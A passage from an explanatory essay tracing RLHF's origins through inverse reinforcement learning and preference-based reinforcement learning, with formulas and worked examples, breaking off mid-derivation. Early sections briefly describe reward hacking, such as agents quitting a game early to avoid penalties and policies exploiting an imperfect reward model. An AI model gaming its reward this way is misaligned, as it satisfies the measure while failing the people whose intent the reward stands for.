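# Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning as Ancestors of RLHF

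## What RLHF is and what would make an older method its ancestor

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare samples of that behaviour, researchers fit a model that predicts which sample a person will prefer, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the system to score well on that model. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari video games. It became widely known through its use in language models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

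Two older lines of research could be the ancestor of RLHF. Inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 1998, learns from examples of people's own behaviour, while preference-based reinforcement learning, which dates from 2011, learns from people's rankings of a machine's behaviour. Identifying the ancestor matters for more than assigning credit. Some researchers who worried about the safety of advanced AI hoped that machines could learn human values by inferring rewards from what people do. Commentators now disagree about whether RLHF continues that programme, replaces it or abandons it, and each view depends on an assumption about where RLHF came from.

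### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. The learner, or agent, is in some state and takes an action; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. In a video game, the state might be the picture on the screen, the action a push of the joystick, and the reward the points scored. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A policy can assign one action to each state, but more often it gives each possible action a probability.

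*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formal model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

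A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from a start to an end, and a segment is a continuous piece of one. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less when γ is below 1:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a trajectory with rewards of 1, 0 and 4 has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 4, or 4.24. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in both the environment and the policy.

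All of this assumes that somebody can write down the reward function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that is to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear which one. A designer can try an approximation, but an agent that optimises it will often score well without doing what the designer intended. This is called reward hacking, and Kaufmann and colleagues mention a simple case in which agents quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Both candidate ancestors of RLHF respond to this difficulty by taking information about the goal from people's behaviour or judgements, so that an engineer doesn't have to spell it out.

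### The three steps of RLHF

The familiar RLHF recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy is the probability it gives each possible next token. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far. In InstructGPT's training, the reward model scored only complete responses, so each episode consisted of one prompt and one response.

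First, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is ordinary supervised learning. Training raises the probability of the text the contractors wrote, without using a reward.

The researchers next trained a reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the responses came from the model that the team had just fine-tuned on demonstrations. The reward model was a second network, with 6 billion parameters, trained to take in a prompt and a response and put out a single number, higher for responses that the contractors liked better. In a test with separate groups of contractors, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by people whose rankings they had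 trained on and 70% of the choices made by other people. The contractors agreed with one another in about 73% of cases, so a much higher figure was unlikely.

In the last step the researchers optimised the policy against the reward model. They took 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels at all. The language model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the policy towards responses with higher scores. The quantity to maximise was, in its main part,

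r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, π is the policy in training, and π₀ is the policy fixed at the end of the demonstration step. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It penalises the new policy for drifting from the old one. If the new policy is ten times as likely as the old one to give some response, that response's score falls by 2.3β. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the contractors' judgement, and a policy optimised against it without a penalty will find responses that score well for bad reasons.

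Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. The labellers preferred even the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

RLHF does not require the demonstration step. The generic algorithm that Kaufmann and colleagues describe alternates between only two phases, reward learning and reinforcement learning. It collects comparisons of recent behaviour, updates the reward model, trains the policy on that model, and repeats. Anyone who traces RLHF to research on demonstrations therefore has to say whether they mean this two-phase core or only the recipe for language models.

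### From comparisons to scores

People supply comparisons, while reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which says how likely a person is to prefer item A to item B if each has a score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the exponent is −1 and the probability is 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73.

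Researchers fit a reward model by using the formula to infer scores from people's choices. They adjust the network's parameters to maximize the probability that the formula gives to those choices. In a game or a robotics task, the item is a segment of a trajectory, and its score is the sum of the predicted rewards at its steps, so a judgement about a whole segment can yield a reward for each step in it.

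Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Researchers have to set the level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

The formula also assumes that people err often when two items are close in score and almost never when they are far apart. Because people sometimes err even on obvious cases, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random. The predicted probability that the human prefers the higher-scoring item therefore never rises above 0.95, however wide the gap in scores.

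The model came from outside machine learning. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied it in the 1920s to rate players in tournaments, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons. Elo chess ratings rest on the same idea. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a general rule of choice from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. For two options, his rule reduces to Bradley and Terry's. Christiano and colleagues credit Bradley and Terry for the model and Luce and Roger Shepard for the choice rule. Since the formula originated in neither preference-based reinforcement learning nor inverse reinforcement learning, its presence in a paper is no evidence that the paper descends from one or the other.

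### The two candidates and the dispute between them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations by an agent, usually a human expert, on the assumption that the agent acts well according to that reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use the inferred reward to train a new agent.

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) learns a policy from comparisons or rankings of behaviour instead of numerical rewards. The learner usually produces the behaviour, so the human has to recognise which of two attempts is better but need not be able to perform the task.

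Histories of RLHF differ over which of these to start from. Some begin in 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inferring a reward from observed behaviour. This is a reasonable place to start because RLHF also centres on a reward function that an algorithm recovers from human data and nobody writes by hand. Kaufmann and colleagues begin in 2011, with two papers that independently introduced PbRL, one by Akrour and colleagues and one by Cheng and colleagues. The Kaufmann survey excludes pure IRL because its demonstrations usually arrive in one batch and not in a running exchange with the learner. Starting in 2011 is also reasonable, since people in RLHF compare a machine's outputs.

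A third kind of account names no single ancestor. *Human Preferences for RLHF*, a draft chapter of the RLHF Book textbook, describes RLHF as a convergence of three areas: the study of human preferences in philosophy, psychology and economics; optimal control and reinforcement learning; and modern deep learning. The description is fair, but too broad to help us choose between IRL and PbRL.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Kaufmann and colleagues note that some authors use "PbRL" only for methods that learn a policy directly from preferences, without a reward model, while others include methods that learn a reward first. RLHF looks like a departure from PbRL and a step towards IRL, which always learned rewards, if the term is used narrowly, but it is a form of PbRL, perhaps with more kinds of feedback, if the term is used broadly. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the wider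 category, and say this is their own interpretation of how people use the terms.

They also list reasons to prefer interactive feedback to demonstrations. Demonstrations generally do not determine a unique reward, good ones may be impossible to obtain, a learner that relies on them struggles to surpass the demonstrator, and people do not always act as they would want a machine to act. These are serious objections to IRL as a method, but they do not settle whether it is an ancestor of RLHF, because a new method can descend from one whose faults it was meant to fix.

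### Three tests of descent

"Ancestor" can mean several things, and it helps to test for them separately.

The documentary test is whether researchers say they built on the older method. The evidence is their citations and, better, the sentences that explain them, since researchers also cite work they did not build on. The test is fallible because researchers can forget an influence or mention a neighbouring field out of courtesy.

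The technical test is to identify which parts of a method carried over from earlier work. Four parts matter here: the data people provide, the model of how human judgement or behaviour relates to the reward, what the algorithm learns, and the optimiser that turns this into a policy. All four need checking because two methods can use the same kind of data but learn different things from it. InstructGPT, for instance, uses demonstrations, as IRL does, but its fine-tuning on them only copies them and infers no reward.

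The test of aims concerns the problem the work was meant to solve. Getting a robot to perform a trick that nobody can write a reward for is a different problem from giving a powerful machine the right values, even if the same algorithm might serve for both. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, write explicitly that their procedure aligns GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

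The three tests can give different answers for the same paper, as they do for the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. By the test of documents, it belongs mainly with PbRL. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, and they rule out IRL for behaviour that humans find hard to demonstrate. But they add that their work could count as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot both act to maximise a reward that only the human knows.

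Different parts of the paper's method resemble different older methods. Its data are comparisons of the learner's own behaviour, as in PbRL. It learns a reward function, as do IRL and some forms of PbRL. It uses Bradley and Terry's model of human choice and general-purpose optimisation algorithms from deep reinforcement learning. The opening page cites recent worries about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of machines, and presents the communication of human goals to machines as a step towards addressing them. Historians could read the paper correctly and still disagree about its ancestors, depending on whether they trace methods or purposes.

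## 1998 to 2010: inferring rewards from demonstrations

In reinforcement learning, a researcher normally supplies a reward and an algorithm looks for behaviour that earns it. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem of finding the reward that would explain a given behaviour. As Ramachandran and Amir (2007) restate his definition in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the researcher must determine the reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment.

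Russell and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). They intended IRL to help engineers teach machines skills from an expert's example, and to help scientists find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples of such systems. Neither use concerned the safety of powerful machines, so in its aims, IRL in 2000 was not yet the programme of learning human values that people now compare with RLHF.

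### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell began by describing every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the action the policy chooses in each state must lead to next states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition in a few lines. The condition is a list of inequalities that usually has many solutions.

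Take a woman who comes to a fork in the road every morning. The left road leads to a café and the right road to a library, and her outing ends at whichever she reaches. She always goes left. If she acts optimally, the café's reward must be at least as high as the library's, and her behaviour reveals nothing more. All four of these reward functions pass:

| Reward at the café | Reward at the library | Best road now | Best road if the left one has a toll of 0.5 |
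|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | left | left |
| 1 | 0.9 | left | right |
| −1 | −5 | left | left |
| 0 | 0 | either | right |

The all-zero reward passes because it makes every policy optimal, including hers. An observer who assumes only that she acts optimally cannot rule it out, however many mornings he watches. This ambiguity matters because one reason to want a reward, and not just a record of actions, is to work out what to do when circumstances change. The last column shows that the candidate rewards then make different actions optimal.

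Ng and Russell called the problem degeneracy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with noticing it in 1998, and they worked out what further data would remove much of the ambiguity. Researchers are still studying it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) work with a whole set of feasible rewards, which shrinks as they add data from imperfect demonstrators.

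Ng and Russell's own remedy was to choose, among the rewards that pass, one that makes the observed policy better than its alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. At the fork, this means widening the gap between the rewards for the café and the library. The gap could grow without limit, so the researcher also has to cap the rewards. With limits of 1 and −1, the café gets 1 and the library gets −1. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds such answers efficiently. But the −1 comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule, since nothing the woman did showed that she dislikes libraries.

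Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms also required the expert's complete policy. The third needed only a finite set of observed trajectories. According to slides from Brown University (2024), it was impractical but an important first step.

### Matching an expert without knowing the reward

Pieter Abbeel and Ng took up the engineering use in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Their example is highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else. They write that both of them could drive, but neither could confidently specify a reward for driving well. Replaying an expert's exact path would not help, because the traffic is different each time. They therefore proposed to learn the reward, because reinforcement learning treats it as the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

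They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

In the driving example, one feature might equal 1 when the car has just collided with another car and 0 otherwise, and a second feature might equal 1 when the car is in the right lane. The designer supplies the features φ and so still decides what the reward can depend on. The demonstrations only help to determine the unknown weights w, which set how much each feature counts.

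Abbeel and Ng define a policy's feature expectations as the total amount of each feature it is expected to encounter over time, with later steps discounted. Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's expected return is the weighted sum of these totals. If a learner's feature expectations are close to the expert's, its expected return will therefore also be close, whatever the true weights are, so the learner doesn't need to know them.

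Their algorithm finds such a learner in a loop:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

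Suppose that the only features are right-lane driving and collisions, and that the expert's totals are 8 and 0. The arbitrary first policy has totals of 3 and 1. The weights that best separate the two are 0.98 for the right lane and −0.20 for collisions (the algorithm limits the overall size of the weights). Under these weights, a policy can score higher by staying in the right lane more, even if it crashes more often, so reinforcement learning might return a policy with totals of 8.5 and 2. That policy scores 7.9, above the expert's 7.8. The algorithm then finds weights that put the expert ahead of both policies, 0.18 and −0.98. The expert now scores 1.4 and each of the two policies −0.4. Because collisions now have the larger weight, the next policy will avoid them.

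When the loop stops, no weights make the expert beat every policy in the collection by more than the tolerance. At least one policy must therefore do nearly as well as the expert under the true weights. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on simulated grids of 128 by 128 cells. It came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more. For a driving simulator, one of the two researchers recorded two minutes of driving in each of five styles. The algorithm derived a weight of −0.08 on collisions from a "nice" style that avoided other cars, and +0.23 from a "nasty" style that aimed to hit as many as possible. Judging by eye, they found that the learned policies reproduced all five styles. The method does not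 favour good driving, so the quality of the learned policy depends on the demonstrator's goal.

Abbeel and Ng also warn that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". It uses the weights to find differences between the expert and the learner, so Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* likens them to a classifier that tells the two apart. The warning matters to anyone who cites this work as an early success in learning human values, because Abbeel and Ng guaranteed only that the learner would perform close to the expert's level in the same environment, which is a much weaker result than learning what the expert values.

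The driving experiment looks a little like RLHF in that people judged the machine's own behaviour. After 30 rounds, the researchers inspected the policies in the collection and picked one. But the learning had already finished, and no algorithm learned from their choice.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Abbeel and Ng allowed for an expert who tries to maximise reward and falls short, but they had no model of how the shortfall comes about. Ramachandran and Amir supplied one. They treated each demonstrated action as evidence and used Bayes' rule to update a probability distribution over possible rewards. This requires the probability of each action under each candidate reward R, and they assumed that

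P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a))

Here Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Dividing the right-hand side by its total over all available actions turns it into a probability. α represents confidence in the expert. When α is zero, the expert chooses at random, and as α rises, actions with much lower returns than the best one become very rare. Researchers call such an expert noisily optimal.

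If α is 1 and a woman values the café 1 more than the library, she goes left 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same figure because the two formulas are identical when there are only two options.

Allowing for mistakes also weakens the all-zero reward as an explanation. Under that reward, she is equally likely to take either road, so the probability of ten left turns in ten mornings is about 0.001, compared with about 0.6 under a gap of 3 in the café's favour. Occasional right turns help the researcher estimate how strongly she prefers the café. If she goes there on seven mornings out of ten, the estimated gap is about 0.85. Like comparisons, her choices still do not determine the absolute level of the rewards, and they determine the scale only if the researcher has chosen a value for α.

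Ramachandran and Amir's method requires a lot of computation because each candidate reward has its own Q* values, and finding them means solving a reinforcement learning problem. To reduce this work, their algorithm explores the space of rewards in small steps and keeps track of the current optimal policy, which usually needs only a small update when the reward changes. They then average the sampled rewards. They prove that the optimal policy for this average reward is the best choice if the aim is to act well and not just to estimate the reward.

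In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. However, the demonstrators were programs, so the experiments did not test whether people err in the way the formula assumes. One program had stopped learning shortly before it reached the optimum, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

### Maximum entropy and the sum over trajectories

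Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied an exponential rule to whole trajectories instead of single actions. They kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's feature totals, but pointed out that many different distributions over trajectories meet it. Among these they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one, which favours no trajectory more than the match requires. When the dynamics are deterministic, so that each action has a single certain result, this gives

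P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal returns are equally probable, and one more unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable.

This differs from applying the rule to each action. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same road. A driver who follows the action-level rule is equally likely to take either road at the first junction, so the separate route has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. Under the maximum entropy rule, each route has a probability of one third.

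The maximum entropy rule leads to the formula that RLHF uses for comparisons. If we know that a person chose one of only two trajectories, Z cancels, leaving the Bradley–Terry model with returns as scores. That model is older than IRL, so the match is not evidence that RLHF descends from IRL. It does show how similar comparisons can be to demonstrations, which are choices among all trajectories instead of two.

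With a demonstration, Z does not cancel, and calculating it takes a lot of computation. If there are two possible actions at each of 50 steps, Z has about 10¹⁵ terms. Researchers cannot leave it out, because they could then make the demonstrations look as probable as they liked by raising the reward of every trajectory. Fitting the weights also requires comparing the demonstrations' feature totals with the average totals predicted under the current reward, and that average runs over every possible trajectory too.

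Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every possible trajectory. Trajectories that reach the same state at the same time have the same possible continuations, so their algorithm works backwards from the end and keeps one subtotal per state. It then works forwards to find how often the predicted trajectories visit each state. The computation grows with the number of states, actions and steps instead of the number of trajectories. But the algorithm must repeat both passes whenever the reward weights change. It also needs a known model of the environment with few enough states to go through one by one, so it could not be used directly on a robot whose state is a camera image.

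A road network suits it well. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the Pittsburgh area as more than 300,000 road segments and collected over 100,000 miles of driving from 25 taxi drivers. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most probable route covered on average 79% of the distance the driver took, compared with 72% for the fastest route and 77% for the action-level rule. Even here, they restricted the sum to a class of reasonably good routes to save computing time.

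When actions have uncertain results, the 2008 formula is only an approximation. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles this case properly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular formulation of IRL.

### Signs of descent from IRL

A later method that descends from this work might share four features with it: expert demonstrations as data, a model of the human as noisily optimal, a learned reward function, and reinforcement learning inside the loop. Some of these are better evidence of descent than others. A learned reward is weak evidence by itself, because some forms of PbRL also learn one. The noisily optimal model became part of IRL only after the first few years, and later researchers could have found its formula elsewhere. Demonstrations are more distinctive, provided that the method infers a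 reward from them instead of copying them.

IRL and RLHF both combine reward learning with reinforcement learning, but they use reinforcement learning at different stages. In IRL, researchers cannot tell how well a candidate reward explains a demonstration until they have worked out how an agent with that reward would behave, so learning the reward requires reinforcement learning or a similar planning calculation. In RLHF, the reward model can be fitted without this step, because it scores the two items being compared and researchers check the scores against the person's choice. RLHF uses reinforcement learning afterwards to train the policy and, where the process repeats, to produce new behaviour for people to compare. A method that must solve the control problem to fit its reward is therefore much closer to IRL than one that fits a reward first and optimises it later.

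## 2011 to 2016: learning from ranked trajectories

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns from demonstrations, so it needs someone who can perform the task. At the 2011 ECML PKDD machine learning conference, two groups presented methods that learn from comparisons of behaviour instead. Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) to their papers. A third paper at the conference also had "preference" in its title, but it restated IRL in terms of decision theory and still learned from demonstrations.

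### Ranking whole policies

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wrote *Preference-Based Policy Learning* with swarms of small robots in mind. An engineer can watch two attempts by a swarm and tell which is better, but she usually cannot write a reward for the individual robot, because she knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot must do to achieve it. She cannot demonstrate the behaviour either, since she would have to act as one robot among many, with only that robot's few sensors. A simulator is not much help, because large swarms are slow to simulate and real robots differ slightly from one another.

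The method uses this ability in a loop. The robot runs a policy in front of the expert, who ranks it against the policies she has already seen. An algorithm fits a scoring function to all her rankings. The robot then tries new policies on its own, scores each one, and shows the expert the most promising one to rank next.

The scoring function needs a description of the robot's behaviour. Each policy was a small neural network with 121 weights, but the weights describe behaviour poorly, because a tiny change in them can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up somewhere else. Akrour and colleagues therefore described a policy by what the robot's sensors and motors recorded during its run. An algorithm grouped similar readings into "sensorimotor states", and the description of a run was the fraction of time the robot spent in each. The score was a weighted sum of these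 fractions. Abbeel and Ng's reward is also a weighted sum of features, but a designer supplied those features.

An evolutionary algorithm searched for new policies by repeatedly making random changes to the best network so far. The search added a bonus for behaviour unlike anything the expert had seen, because a sensorimotor state that had never come up added nothing to the score.

In one experiment, a robot had to cross a maze and tried 70 policies by itself between questions to the expert. It reached the goal after showing the expert 39 policies on average, compared with 140 for the same kind of search guided by the expert's judgement alone. In a second experiment, in which two robots had to explore an arena together, the learned score reduced the number of questions by a factor of about ten. The score was less useful on a grid of only 16 squares, where a search for novel behaviour found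 an optimal policy sooner.

The savings come from having a person judge only a sample of the behaviour and a model of her judgement cover the rest, as in InstructGPT. These experiments, however, used simulated robots and a programmed rule in place of the expert, to make them reproducible. In the maze, for instance, the rule ranked one run above another if it came closer to the goal or reached it earlier.

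Akrour and colleagues conclude that their method "can be seen as a variant of Inverse Optimal Control", a term they use for both IRL and the direct copying of demonstrations. One of the two founding papers of PbRL therefore links its method to IRL, which counts against histories that treat the two as rivals. The paper also describes the learned score as an embedded "system of values", a phrase that resembles later descriptions of teaching machines human values. Akrour and colleagues had a more modest use in mind, in which a robot could compute the score on board and use it to adjust its policy as its motors wore out.

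### Ranking single actions

In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues approached the problem from preference learning, a branch of machine learning that fits models to rankings. They built on an existing algorithm that improves a policy by simulation. In each of many sample states, the algorithm tries every action, follows the current policy from there, and averages each action's total reward over several such runs, or roll-outs. It then trains a classifier to pick the best action in each state. The classifier becomes the new policy, and the process repeats.

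This wastes much of the information from the simulation. A state yields a training example only if one action beats all the others by a statistically significant margin. If two actions tie for best, the algorithm discards the state, even if both are far better than a third.

Cheng and colleagues kept every pair of actions with a clear difference between them. They used these pairs to train a label ranker, a model that takes a state and outputs an ordering of all the actions. Their ranker used a separate model for each pair of actions, or 136 models for 17 actions, and combined the models' votes to order the actions.

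They tested the method on two standard problems: balancing a pole on a cart, and "mountain car", in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They divided the available force into 3, 5, 9 or 17 levels, each a possible action. As the number of actions grew, the classifier succeeded less often, while the label ranker did about as well. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), a longer version of the work, reports that in one test with nine actions the classifier could use 15% of the sampled states and the label ranker 54%.

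The comparisons in these tests came from numerical rewards, so the gain was in efficiency. A second study used no numerical reward, and tested its method on a simulation of chemotherapy in which higher doses shrink the tumour but poison the patient. Earlier researchers who applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the same simulation had to choose four thresholds and eight scores, including a reward of −60 for the patient's death. Cheng and colleagues call the −60 "rather arbitrary".

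Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced it with a rule for comparing treatments. A treatment that the patient survives is better than one that kills him. If he survives both, one treatment is better only if it is at least as good on both final tumour size and peak toxicity. Otherwise the rule leaves the two unranked. After training on 1,000 simulated patients, the learned policy achieved a combination of tumour size and toxicity that no random mixture of fixed doses could match. It also led to fewer deaths than fixed or random doses.

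Cheng and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method can leave treatments unranked, whereas numerical rewards put any two outcomes in order. RLHF lacks this advantage because its reward model assigns a number to every response. RLHF also learns a reward, which the label ranker does not. In both respects RLHF is closer to Akrour and colleagues' method than to Cheng and colleagues', although both methods belong to PbRL.

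### Demonstrations as evidence of preferences

Preference elicitation is the problem of finding out which outcomes a decision maker prefers and by how much. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) pointed out that IRL is a preference elicitation problem. The decision maker is an agent acting in an environment, and the researcher infers its preferences from its actions.

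Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis generalised the method of Ramachandran and Amir, who assumed that an agent chooses better actions exponentially more often, at a rate set by a number α. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis estimated α along with the reward. Their algorithm draws a candidate reward and α, calculates how likely an agent with that pair would be to take the recorded actions, and keeps or rejects the pair accordingly. After 10,000 draws, the kept pairs show which combinations of preference (the reward) and skill (α) could explain the behaviour.

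With such an estimate, a learner can outperform the demonstrator. Suppose a woman prefers the café to the library but absent-mindedly takes the wrong road on three mornings out of ten. A learner that copies her will make the same mistakes, while one that has inferred her preference will go to the café every day. In 100 random mazes and 100 other random environments, policies based on the estimated rewards generally scored higher than the demonstrator, measured by the demonstrator's true reward, while earlier IRL methods on average did not. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the simulated demonstrators erred in exactly the way it assumes.

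Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, extended the approach to several demonstrators who may have different goals. The method can distinguish these goals, whereas InstructGPT's reward model combined all its contractors' judgements into one score.

Neither paper uses comparisons between two pieces of behaviour, so both belong to IRL despite their vocabulary. The older term has led to some inconsistent labelling. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the work of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis under utility or preference elicitation, alongside research from economics.

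### APRIL: demonstrate, rank and retrain

In *APRIL: Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) tried to use less of the expert's time, which is the scarce resource in PbRL. Christiano and colleagues say they followed the basic approach of this paper and one other.

The loop is the same as in 2011, but the expert answers a simpler question. The robot demonstrates a trajectory, and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The algorithm uses this one bit of information to update its model of her preferences, then searches for the next policy to demonstrate.

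The model is a utility function, which gives each trajectory a score:

J(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here uₖ is the fraction of time that trajectory u spends in sensorimotor state k, and the weights w are unknown. Each answer from the expert adds a constraint on them:

J(better) − J(worse) ≥ 1 − ξ

The number ξ, which cannot be negative, is a slack term that lets the algorithm violate a constraint at a price, in case the expert has contradicted herself. Among all the possible weights, the algorithm chooses those that minimise

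½ (w₁² + … + wₙ²) + C × (sum of the slacks)

where C sets the price. The algorithm has to keep the weights small because otherwise it could produce a gap of 1 between any two trajectories, however similar, by scaling the weights up. Requiring a fixed gap from the smallest possible weights amounts to looking for the widest gap that weights of a fixed size can produce. This is the principle of the support vector machine, a standard tool of machine learning at the time.

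Suppose a robot has only two sensorimotor states, "next to a wall" and "moving freely". Trajectory A spends 20% of its time next to a wall and 80% moving freely, while B spends 60% and 40%. The expert prefers A. The smallest weights that satisfy her judgement are −1.25 for the wall and +1.25 for moving freely, so A scores 0.75 and B scores −0.25.

Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, APRIL's constraint involves no probabilities. It has no further effect once the gap between two trajectories' scores reaches 1, whereas under Bradley–Terry a wider gap always makes the observed choice more probable. RLHF therefore did not get its usual model of human judgement from APRIL, although the two use much the same loop.

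APRIL's main innovation was its way of choosing the next trajectory to demonstrate. Showing the one with the highest score is a poor strategy, because states the robot has never been in have a weight of zero. Suppose that trajectory C spends 10% of its time next to a wall, 40% moving freely and 50% in a new state, perhaps close to another robot. C scores 0.38, well below A, so a robot that relied on this score would not show C to the expert and would never find out whether she likes it.

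Akrour and colleagues instead calculated what the robot would learn from each possible answer. For every candidate, the algorithm fits the weights twice, once as if the expert had preferred the candidate and once as if she had preferred the current best. If she preferred C to A, for example, the unknown state would get a weight of 1.83, and C would score 0.83. The algorithm multiplies the candidate's score under the first set of weights by a rough estimate of how plausible that answer is, does the same for the current best's score under the second set, and adds the two results. The robot then demonstrates a trajectory from the policy with the highest total. A candidate can therefore be chosen either because the expert will probably like it or because she might like it a great deal.

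Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with Abbeel and Ng's IRL method on mountain car and on a modified version of the chemotherapy simulation. On chemotherapy, IRL found the optimal policy in its second round, and APRIL caught up after about 15 comparisons. On mountain car, IRL took seven rounds on average, and APRIL again took about 15 comparisons. A general-purpose search algorithm that did not learn a model of the expert was still behind both when the experiments ended.

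IRL was faster, but it began with a complete expert demonstration, whereas APRIL began with none and received one yes-or-no answer at a time. On small problems, then, about 15 such answers can make up for the lack of a demonstration. As in 2011, a rule gave the answers. For chemotherapy, the better treatment under this rule was the one with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity, a kind of numerical trade-off that Cheng and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

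### IRL as a ranking that the expert always wins

Akrour and colleagues also compare their approach with IRL. Both alternate between learning a return and learning a policy. After each new policy, IRL adjusts the reward so that the expert again scores higher than the new policy, while PbRL adjusts the utility to agree with the expert's latest ranking.

The mathematical link is closer than this description suggests. In each round, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for weights w, of length at most 1, that put the expert ahead of every earlier policy by the largest possible margin t. If μ(E) stands for the expert's feature totals and μ(k) for those of the learner's k-th policy, the condition is

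w·μ(E) − w·μ(k) ≥ t for every k

where the dot means "multiply each weight by its feature total and add up". As long as t is positive, we can divide both sides by it and write v for w/t:

v·μ(E) − v·μ(k) ≥ 1 for every k

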